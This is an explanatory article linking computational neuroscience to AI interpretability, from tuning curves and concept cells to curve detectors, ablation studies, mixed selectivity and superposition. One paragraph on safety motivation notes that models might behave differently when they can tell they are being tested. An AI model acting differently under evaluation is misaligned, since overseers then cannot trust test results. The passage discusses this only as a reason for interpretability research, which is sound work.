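# Computational neuroscience as a source of methods and critiques for AI interpretability

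## What brains and neural networks have in common as objects of study

Computational neuroscience is the mathematical study of nervous systems. Its researchers model nerve cells and the circuits they form, and analyse recordings of neural activity to work out what information it carries. Interpretability is a younger field within artificial intelligence (AI), whose researchers try to explain why a trained neural network produces the outputs it does. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the explanation inside the network, by finding its parts and how they interact. They have taken many of their methods from neuroscience, and neuroscientists have raised some of the sharpest doubts about those methods.

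Neuroscience and AI interpretability can exchange ideas because brains and neural networks are alike in a few specific ways, but the exchange sometimes goes wrong because they differ in others. The word "neuron" is especially easy to misread because it can mean either a living cell or a small piece of arithmetic.

### Artificial neurons and layers

An artificial neuron, or unit, takes in a list of numbers and puts out a single number. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant known as the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function f:

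a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output a is the unit's activation. A common choice for f is the rectified linear function (ReLU), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2 and a bias of −0.1 receives inputs of 2, 1 and 3. The total is 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −0.5 and the unit outputs 0, where it stays if that input rises further.

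Without the nonlinearity f, the network could compute very little. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a hundred layers of purely linear units could compute nothing that one layer could not. The nonlinearity lets later units respond to conditions and combinations, such as one feature being present without another, and it is also a large part of why networks are hard to interpret.

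A layer is a group of units that work side by side, usually on the same inputs but each with its own weights. For any given input, a layer of 3,000 units produces 3,000 activations, which researchers treat as a vector, or a point in a space with 3,000 dimensions. Each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of these activations. Its weights define a direction in the space, and only the vector's component along that direction affects the sum. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally, may therefore correspond to a direction involving many units rather than to a single unit.

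### The transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. It then passes these vectors, one for each position in the text, through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and vectors with 768 entries.

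What travels up the stack at each position is the residual stream. Each part of the network reads the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

x′ = x + attention(x)
x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Parts add to the stream instead of replacing it, so a much later layer can read what an early layer wrote. Each entry in the stream is a running total of everything earlier parts have written to it and has no nonlinearity of its own, so it is not a neuron in the sense above.

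The attention step moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel (12 per layer in the small GPT-2). At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes dot products of the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted average of the values into the current position's stream. For example, the next word after "The keys that Maria left on the table" should probably be "are" or "were", and the evidence for a plural verb is seven words back. A head whose query at "table" matches the key at "keys" can carry that evidence forward.

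The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each position separately. It uses a matrix multiplication to map the stream vector to a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinearity to each hidden unit, and projects the result back down to the stream's width. People usually call these hidden units the model's "neurons." The small GPT-2 has 3,072 of them per layer, or 36,864 in total. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the token's vector with the final stream vector, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

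No one chooses the weights by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random parameters (the weights and biases), have the model guess the next word of real text, and use an algorithm to adjust every parameter slightly so that the right answer becomes a little more likely. They repeat this trillions of times. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters.

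### Spikes, firing rates and electrodes

A biological neuron also combines many inputs into one output, but it does so over time, using electricity and chemistry. At rest, the inside of the cell sits at roughly −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Signals from other cells arrive at junctions called synapses and push this voltage up or down. If the voltage rises past a threshold, around −55 millivolts in a typical cell, the cell produces a spike, a swing of about 100 millivolts that lasts about a millisecond and travels along the cell's output fibre to other cells. Spikes are close to all-or-none, meaning that a stronger input does not make them noticeably bigger, so a neuron signals to distant cells through the timing and number of its spikes.

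The simplest summary of a neuron's activity is its firing rate, the number of spikes divided by the time over which the experimenter counts them. A neuron that spikes 12 times in 200 milliseconds fires at 60 spikes per second. A long counting window hides fast changes, while a short one holds too few spikes to give a steady rate. The count also varies somewhat from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, so experimenters usually repeat the stimulus and average the counts.

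Most recordings of neurons are made from outside the cell. An electrode, which is a fine conductor, picks up the small voltage changes that nearby spikes cause in the surrounding fluid. One electrode often picks up several cells at once, so the experimenter has to use the shape of each signal to decide which cell it came from. This step is called spike sorting. Modern Neuropixels probes also record from outside the cells, with thousands of sites on thin silicon shanks (Musacchio 2026, *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*). Even so, any such recording samples a tiny fraction of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

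Computational neuroscientists have long modelled a cell's firing rate as a weighted sum of the rates of its inputs, passed through a nonlinearity. Artificial neurons use the same equation, with activations in place of rates. An analysis that takes a table of firing rates, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each cell, will run just as well on a table of activations. This is the practical reason so many techniques have crossed over with little modification.

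The comparison between neural networks and brains is loose, though. An activation is one exact number for each token and has no duration, whereas a firing rate is an average that an experimenter calculates from a series of spikes. Many nonlinearities in language models allow slightly negative outputs, but no cell can fire at a negative rate. Brains are also full of loops, in which a neuron's output returns to it through other cells. Computer scientists call artificial networks with such loops recurrent. A transformer instead processes each token in a single pass from its bottom layer to its top layer. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an article on the neuroscience news site *The Transmitter*, describes transformers as un-brain-like because they lack internal dynamics and any ability to tell time.

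### The missing description

Researchers can observe the behaviour of a brain or a neural network and, at least in part, its components. When a monkey reaches for the target on the left, or a language model finishes a sentence in good French, many simple parts are active. Researchers lack an account of which intermediate quantities the system computed, in what order, and where.

More data does not by itself explain how a network produces its behaviour. Quanta Magazine compares having a language model's parameters and activations to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron. This access gives researchers advantages over those who study living tissue, but the numbers do not show them how the model will respond to a new prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that no one has a mechanistic account of how people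 produce text either, so learning that language models work the way human writers do would not help much.

Neural networks often don't solve problems the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and then subtract twelve. The transformer learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers recognised the method only after taking the network apart. Sharkey and colleagues also describe image classifiers that identified certain fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. These classifiers were often correct, but for a reason no designer intended, and they would fail on a picture of the same fish in a river.

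Examples like the fish explain much of the interest in interpretability among people who worry about AI safety. Developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Testing shows how a model behaves on the tests, but it gives less evidence of why, and therefore of what the model will do in a situation nobody thought to test or when it can tell that someone is testing it. If researchers could read the computation directly, they would have evidence that does not depend on the model's outputs looking right. Sharkey and colleagues hope interpretability can be used to monitor systems for internal signs of dangerous behaviour, predict what models will do in unfamiliar conditions, and change a mechanism once someone has found it. They judged in early 2025 that the field still had considerable work left on most of these uses. Researchers also disagree about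 what would count as understanding a network.

One account describes two broad strategies for interpreting a neural network. In reverse engineering, a researcher divides the network into parts, proposes a function for each part, and tests the proposals. In concept-based work, the researcher starts from a concept the network might use, such as "this sentence is false", and searches for a component that corresponds to it. Neuroscientists use similar strategies. Some record from a cell and try stimuli until they find what drives it, while others pick a variable, such as the direction of a movement, and look for where in the recorded activity they can read it off. Much of what neuroscience can offer interpretability is long experience of how each strategy misleads researchers.

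### How the ideas travelled

The earliest exchanges between neuroscience and computing concerned how to build machines. In a 1943 paper, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, trying to describe the nervous system, modeled each nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off and showed that networks of such cells could perform simple logical calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the artificial neural network to that paper. In 1945 John von Neumann set out the architecture of the digital computer in a 49-page report whose only citation was to McCulloch and Pitts.

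AI's later borrowing from neuroscience was more selective. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) credits neuroscience with contributions to convolutional networks and reinforcement learning. Convolutional networks scan an image with small repeated filters, much as cells early in the visual system each respond to a small patch of the scene. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from reward. Machine learning then developed largely independently of neuroscience. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who thinks AI should still draw on the brain, said on a podcast from The Transmitter (2024) that transformers bear very little resemblance to anything he would expect to find in a brain.

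Interpretability researchers wanted ways to study networks that already existed, and neuroscience had been developing such methods for a century. Sharkey and colleagues describe early work on single artificial neurons as a homage to the neuron doctrine, the principle that the individual nerve cell is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. The doctrine met a similar difficulty in both fields, as investigators kept finding neurons that respond to several kinds of thing. One explanation that interpretability researchers propose is superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons.

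There is some dispute about how much AI and neuroscience have borrowed from each other. *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 26 October 2026) presented a citation analysis by Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra. Duarte found that the link between the fields is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly borrows tools from AI, while much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts. In Duarte's reading, the machinery of recent AI owes surprisingly little to neuroscience, and its resemblance to the brain is now mostly conceptual.

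Citations can miss neuroscience's influence on AI, because researchers tend to stop citing the source of an idea once it is common knowledge. A researcher who switches off part of a language model to see what breaks is doing what neuroscientists do with lesions, but may cite only the last interpretability paper to have done the same. Two commentaries listed alongside the analysis on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page raise related objections. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate the influence of neuroscience, and suggests tracing the history through the people who carried ideas between the fields. The other argues that the rising absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is itself a sign of substantial influence, and that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. A parallel is weaker evidence than a citation, since engineers can arrive at the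 same solution independently.

David Sussillo's career connects the two fields. He took a doctorate in computational neuroscience with Larry Abbott, a leading theorist of neural circuits, then worked at Google Brain and later Meta Reality Labs while holding an appointment at Stanford. The selected publications on The Transmitter's *David Sussillo* page cover both brains and artificial networks. One concerns computation in the prefrontal cortex, and another, "Opening the black box", concerns how to work out what a trained recurrent network is doing. "Opening the black box" is effectively interpretability research, and it grew out of questions about brains. Sussillo's memoir, *Emergence*, excerpted in The Transmitter's *David Sussillo on persistence, luck and the bonds between life and work* in 2026, explains the difference between recurrent and one-directional networks to general readers.

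*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with Sussillo in The Transmitter, describes the two fields as having diverged and asks where they might still meet. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term. The first expectation fits Duarte's finding that AI mostly contributes tools. The second is more speculative, but interpretability is one of the few areas where neuroscience already visibly contributes to AI. People without neuroscience training have also begun to take part in this exchange. The blog post *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* describes a talk that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the best-known figures in mechanistic interpretability, gave by video at a computational neuroscience meeting.

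## Recording one neuron at a time

To find out what a nerve cell responds to, neuroscientists typically place an electrode next to it, change one property of a stimulus in small steps, and record the firing rate at each step. A plot of the rate against the property is the cell's tuning curve. Researchers usually name the cell after the stimulus at the curve's peak, calling it an "edge detector" or a "face cell", for example. Interpretability researchers copied the whole method, including the naming, which causes much of the trouble in both fields.

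### Cells in a cat's visual cortex

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a cat's visual cortex and getting no response to the light and dark spots they showed it. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how, after several hours on one cell, they slid a glass slide into their instrument and the cell suddenly fired rapidly. It was responding to the thin shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the cat's eye, not to the spot on the slide, and only when that line was within a narrow range of angles.

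Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, turned the accident into a method. They shone patterns of light on a screen in front of anaesthetised cats and recorded 303 cortical cells. For each cell they looked for the receptive field, the region of the retina where light could change the cell's firing. They classed 233 cells as simple. The receptive fields of these cells consisted of side-by-side strips, and light on one strip raised the firing rate while light on its neighbour lowered it. For many simple cells the best stationary stimulus was a bright slit that just covered the central strip, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it.

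A bell-shaped curve is a common description of this kind of tuning:

r(θ) = b + A · exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²)

Here r is the firing rate, θ is the orientation of the slit, θ₀ is the orientation that gives the highest rate, b is the baseline rate, A is the height of the peak above the baseline, and σ sets the width of the curve. A cell with a baseline of 5 spikes per second, a peak height of 45 and a σ of 15 degrees fires at 50 spikes per second at its best orientation, at about 32 when the slit is 15 degrees off, and at 5.5 when it is 45 degrees off.

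A tuning curve only shows how a neuron responds to the property the experimenter varied. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, a methods paper on such measurements, gives the example of a cell that responds to bars at 45 degrees, but more strongly when the bar moves up and to the right than when it moves down and to the left. An experimenter who flashed stationary bars would never learn about the cell's preference for one direction of motion.

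Hubel and Wiesel faced a harder version of this problem with the other 70 cells, which they classed as complex. One of these cells did not respond to round spots of any size. After trying many shapes, they discovered that it responded to a thin horizontal slit at many positions in the field, which no map made with spots would have predicted.

They also proposed how the cells might be wired. A simple cell could get its long, narrow field by adding up inputs from several cells with round fields arranged in a row, and a complex cell could add up inputs from simple cells that share an orientation. They inferred this wiring from the cells' responses because they could not see the connections.

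### Grandmother cells and Jennifer Aniston

In 1972, the British physiologist Horace Barlow drew on findings like these to propose a general theory that perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level cells out of a very large population. Each cell would represent something about as complex as what a word names, and faster firing would mean greater certainty that it is present. A whole scene would activate a combination of these cells, much as a sentence combines words.

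Critics often attacked a more extreme idea, the "grandmother cell", a single cell that fires for one's grandmother and nothing else. The label comes from a comic story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students around 1969. A brain that worked this way would be unable to recognize the grandmother if that one cell died, and it would need a spare cell for everyone it had yet to meet.

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported human recordings that looked surprisingly close to the caricature. Their subjects were epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. One cell fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people. In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) describe another cell that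 fired for Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman, drawings of Berry, and her written name. Researchers later called these "concept cells".

In 2008, Quian Quiroga and colleagues explained why they did not think they had found grandmother cells. An experimenter can show a patient perhaps a hundred pictures and record from a few dozen cells, out of hundreds of millions. If only one cell in the brain responded to Aniston, the chance of recording from it would be practically zero. Many cells must therefore respond to her, and each probably responds to other things that nobody showed the patient. The Aniston cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. Feucht and Bau write that Gabriel Kreiman, a member of the 2005 team, has since come to doubt this line of work.

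### The same steps in an image classifier

Researchers at Google and then OpenAI applied the routine to artificial networks, publishing mostly in the online journal *Distill*. They mainly studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. A unit here means one of the network's filters.

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare this search for a unit's preferred stimulus to Hubel and Wiesel's experiment. These dataset examples show what the unit does on realistic images, but they can be misleading. When several things often occur together in photographs, it is hard to tell which one activates the unit. For example, many of the images that most strongly activate one InceptionV1 unit are of clocks, though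 the unit responds to curves.

Feature visualisation avoids this problem by building the stimulus from scratch. A researcher starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. Hubel and Wiesel could only guess at shapes because nobody can do this calculation for a neuron in a cat's brain. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization* that the plain version mostly produces meaningless high-frequency patterns. Their remedies include penalising fine-grained noise and randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image between steps so that only robust patterns survive. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures but make it harder to tell how much of the picture comes from the network rather than the constraint.

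A single optimised image can also show only part of what activates a unit. One unit's image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes, but all had fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture also activated the unit.

The most thorough single-unit study in this tradition concerned curves, which are easy to draw. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten InceptionV1 units and concentrated on one, numbered 3b:379. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves facing the wrong way. The groups matched different levels of activation. Some of the images with no apparent curve activated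 the unit anyway, and many of these turned out to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. (Hours of looking at curves had produced afterimages, which made the faint ones hard to judge.)

To measure tuning curves, the team rotated images that activated one curve unit. As the images turned, that unit's activation fell along a bell-shaped curve and the unit for the next orientation became active. Together, the ten units covered most orientations. The team also drew artificial curves with varying orientation and curvature, which raised the activation of unit 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Some barely visible changes to a drawing shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the unit is less robust than a smooth tuning curve suggests.

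The unit's role the rest of the time is less clear. It is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Cammarata and colleagues estimated how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average output, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible given the faint curves, but they did not rule out a minor second role.

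In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) list seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors and describe three (dataset examples, synthetic images and tuning curves) as classic methods of visual neuroscience. They credit the vision scientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves. Three other kinds of evidence rely on the network's weights, which have no readable counterpart in recordings from a cat's neurons. The weights show that each curve detector adds up simpler detectors placed along the curve, much like the wiring that Hubel and Wiesel had to infer. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team set the weights of a small network by hand this way, and its units responded to drawn curves roughly as the learned ones did.

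The curve detector work is strong evidence that some network neurons detect what their names describe. But it took months instead of the week the team had expected, and it covered only ten neurons in an early layer. Those neurons also left gaps in the range of curve orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a sparse autoencoder found features that fill some of these gaps and that no single neuron represented.

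### A Spider-Man neuron

The closest match to the human recordings came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to pair images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a unit that responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of the character, spiders, and the written word "spider". They found no unit for Jennifer Aniston alone, but a unit for *Friends* responds to her. Neurons in older image classifiers generalised less. InceptionV1's person detector, for example, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

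CLIP's units also affected what the model did. One responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the team could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating that unit. In the course notes, Sheridan Feucht finds the comparison with the brain a little odd, because CLIP is trained to map pictures and words to the same meanings. Some knowledge had no unit of its own. CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron, according to OpenAI's summary of the work.

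### Selective units and important units

A well-tuned unit may still contribute little to the network's output. Neuroscientists can rarely remove one cell from an animal and measure the effect, but in an artificial network it is easy. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three image classifiers of increasing size, trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and large photographs (ImageNet). They borrowed a selectivity index from neuroscience:

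selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class of image that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class, and 0 means its average activation is the same for every class.

They then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network performed. If the network relied mainly on selective units, removing them should have done the most damage. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although nearly all of that effect came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, highly selective units were no more important than the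 others.

The same study found that networks that memorise depend more heavily on single units. Morcos and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels, so that a network could fit those images only by memorising them, and then removed increasing numbers of units at random. Accuracy fell faster in these networks than in networks trained on correct labels. To test whether the pattern also appeared without shuffled labels, they trained 200 networks of identical design on the same correct data. The five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues attribute this to memorising networks using more of their capacity, which makes a random removal more likely to affect something the network relies on.

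These results do not count against the curve detectors. The index measures selectivity for whole classes, and curves occur in photographs of many classes, so a perfect curve detector could score close to zero. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not tested selectivity for features. They also measured damage across all classes at once. On a test with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit could ruin one class and leave the rest untouched, yet lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examined classes separately and found that some units matter a great deal for particular classes, even though removing them has little effect on overall accuracy. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which removing a single "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

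Removing one unit at a time can miss that unit's role if others carry the same information and compensate, and it cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos addressed that question in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by penalising class selectivity during training. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they conclude that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. The most selective units are the easiest to name, so a researcher who studies only those may misunderstand how the network works.

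### An illusion in BERT

Researchers who used round spots as stimuli had missed complex cells, and the choice of inputs caused similar trouble in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each of the 768 numbers that summarise a sentence in the model's final layer, they looked for the sentences that made that number largest. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221, one of these numbers, were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters handling objects such as a document or a business card.

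The team repeated this with 25 randomly chosen neurons and four collections of text. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The team also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers, and these yielded patterns 82% of the time.

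Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. Similar sentences are close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction for anything. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some found patterns far more readily than others. The team did find some directions with a consistent meaning, along which certain words became steadily more or less common in all four collections, but reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

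The result applies less directly to the hidden units inside BERT's layers. The 768 numbers belong to the residual stream, where there is less reason to expect each one to mean something by itself. Still, the team's advice to test every interpretation on several datasets is easy to follow and applies to hidden units too.

### A neuron for cats and cars

BERT's neuron 221 seemed to have one clear meaning at a time. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already reported a stranger case in 2017, a unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 with the label 4e:55. When they optimised a varied set of images for it, they got cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues returned to the unit in 2020 and described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether the three might share some subtle visual property, and the optimised images suggested otherwise, showing whiskers and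 eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. (Researchers reopened the case in 2026, as the section on language models describes.)

Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic, and they are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists several studies that found them, including one in which the neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average. To account for this, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) sort the inputs that activate a language-model neuron into groups by meaning before describing the neuron in *NeuronScope*. Their descriptions match the neuron's actual activations better than descriptions written in a single pass.

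Polysemantic neurons also make it much harder to trace how a network computes. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher cannot read separately. It is not obvious why training produces such neurons, because InceptionV1 has a neuron in an earlier layer that apparently detects only cars. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

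## Mixed selectivity in the brain and superposition in networks

Neuroscientists knew about cells like InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron before InceptionV1 existed. Such cells are common in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that monkeys and people use for planning and holding things in mind. A prefrontal cell may respond to one picture during one task and to a different picture during another. Neuroscience and AI interpretability each now have a theory of why such neurons exist. People often confuse the two theories because both predict neurons that look incoherent, but their explanations for the mixing are nearly opposite.

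### A memory task for two monkeys

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings of 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two pictures in sequence and had to remember both and their order. In the recognition version of the task, it then saw a second sequence and had to indicate whether it matched the first. In the recall version, it then saw three pictures at once and had to look at the two from the sequence in their original order. There were four possible first pictures, three possible second pictures for each of these, and two versions of the task, making 24 conditions.

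Many of the cells had mixed selectivity, meaning that more than one of these variables affected their firing. The mixing is linear if the effects add up. Suppose a cell fires at 8 spikes per second by default, the recall task adds 5 and picture A adds 10. If the mixing is linear, the cell fires at 23 when picture A appears in the recall task. The mixing is nonlinear if no such sum gives the cell's firing rates, as with a cell that fires at 8 in every condition except picture A during recall, when it fires at 30.

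Rigotti and colleagues then tested how much the population depended on cells with a straightforward preference. For a given variable, such as the task, they altered the recorded responses so that each cell's average firing rate was the same in recognition and recall, leaving the cell's responses to particular combinations of task and pictures. A decoding algorithm could still recover the task from the whole population, and the same was true of the two pictures. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite this result as a warning against assuming that the single neuron is the right unit of explanation. They describe it as decoding after selective neurons "are excluded", which is not quite right, because the analysis kept every cell and the information survived in the cells' responses to combinations.

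### Why a brain might mix

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, note that training a monkey on one demanding task engages roughly 40% of the prefrontal cells that experimenters sample. If each cell could do only one job, the monkey would run out of prefrontal cells after two or three tasks. They explain why cells do several jobs by considering what a downstream neuron can do with the signals it receives. They assume that this neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, which they call a linear readout.

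Suppose an animal should respond to a loud sound or a bright light, but not when both or neither are present, a rule called exclusive-or. Let *a* be 1 when the sound is loud and *b* be 1 when the light is bright. The readout receives input from three neurons. The first fires at rate *a*, the second at rate *b*, and the third mixes the two by either adding or multiplying them.

| Sound (*a*) | Light (*b*) | Third neuron adds (*a* + *b*) | Third neuron multiplies (*a* × *b*) | Should the animal respond? |
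|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |

With the adding neuron, the readout computes

total = c + w₁a + w₂b + w₃(a + b)

The totals for the two "no" conditions add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃, and so do the totals for the two "yes" conditions. A working readout would need both "yes" totals above the threshold and both "no" totals below it, which is impossible because the two pairs have the same sum. If the four conditions are plotted as points, with one axis for each neuron's firing rate, they lie in a plane with the "yes" points at opposite corners of a parallelogram, so no flat boundary separates them from the "no" points. Adding more neurons that respond to sums of *a* and *b* does not help, because the four points still lie in a plane.

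The multiplying neuron lifts one of the four points out of the plane, so they become the corners of a tetrahedron. The total a + b − 2ab is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four conditions in the table, so a threshold of 0.5 solves the task. The linear readout's three weights and constant are enough to set the four totals independently, so it can produce all 16 possible "yes" or "no" labelings of the conditions. With the adding neuron, it can produce only 14. An ordinary ReLU unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 produces exactly a × b on these four inputs.

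The advantage of nonlinear mixing grows with the number of conditions. If two variables can each take *k* values, there are k² combinations, but Fusi and colleagues calculate that separate populations of specialised cells span at most 2k − 1 dimensions, counting a constant offset as one. With ten values each, that is at most 19 dimensions for 100 conditions. In the monkey experiment, cells that only added up the effects of the task and the two pictures could span at most 8 of a possible 24 dimensions by the same count. Nonlinear mixing can supply the rest, provided different cells mix the variables in different ways.

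### When the monkeys made mistakes

Noise in firing rates can push points out of a plane and make the data appear to have extra dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues therefore counted the ways of splitting the conditions into two groups that a linear readout could learn on some trials and still perform on others, and they estimated dimensionality from that count. Splits that depend on noise fail on new trials. By this measure, the prefrontal population reached the maximum dimensionality the task allowed.

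Dimensionality fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. Both pictures could still be decoded accurately on those trials, which suggests the animals had not missed or forgotten either one. The nonlinear part of the mixing had changed. This fits the idea that a readout needs the information in a high-dimensional form, but the evidence is correlational. Something else, such as a lapse of attention, might have disrupted both the mixing and the behaviour.

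The later paper *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar drop in mice that had to combine two visual cues by an exclusive-or rule to know which way to turn for a reward. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, cells carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials than on correct ones. The mice completed both kinds of trial with similar timing, so they had apparently not stopped trying.

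High dimensionality also has drawbacks. Fusi and colleagues give the example of an animal that has to judge which side is louder using two neurons, each of which responds to sound in one ear. A readout trained on a few noisy examples may draw its boundary at the wrong angle. It does better if the brain first reduces the two firing rates to their difference, the only quantity that matters. If a task depends on a single variable, a population that encodes only that variable is best. On this view, the brain discards irrelevant variation and combines the remaining variables in many ways.

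### Storing more features than dimensions

The theory of superposition explains polysemantic neurons as a result of a network having more features to represent than units. A layer with *m* units can have at most *m* directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction and accept some interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to show that trained networks can do this, using artificial data because nobody knows the true list of features in a real network.

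Each input is a list of *n* numbers, one for each made-up feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list *x* into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that stands for feature *i*. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, and *b* is a list of constants. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the error

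L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance the experimenters assigned to feature *i*, and the first sum runs over the training inputs.

Without the ReLU, the network never uses superposition. However sparse the features are, it keeps the *m* most important and drops the rest. With the ReLU, whether it uses superposition depends on sparsity. In one test, the network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

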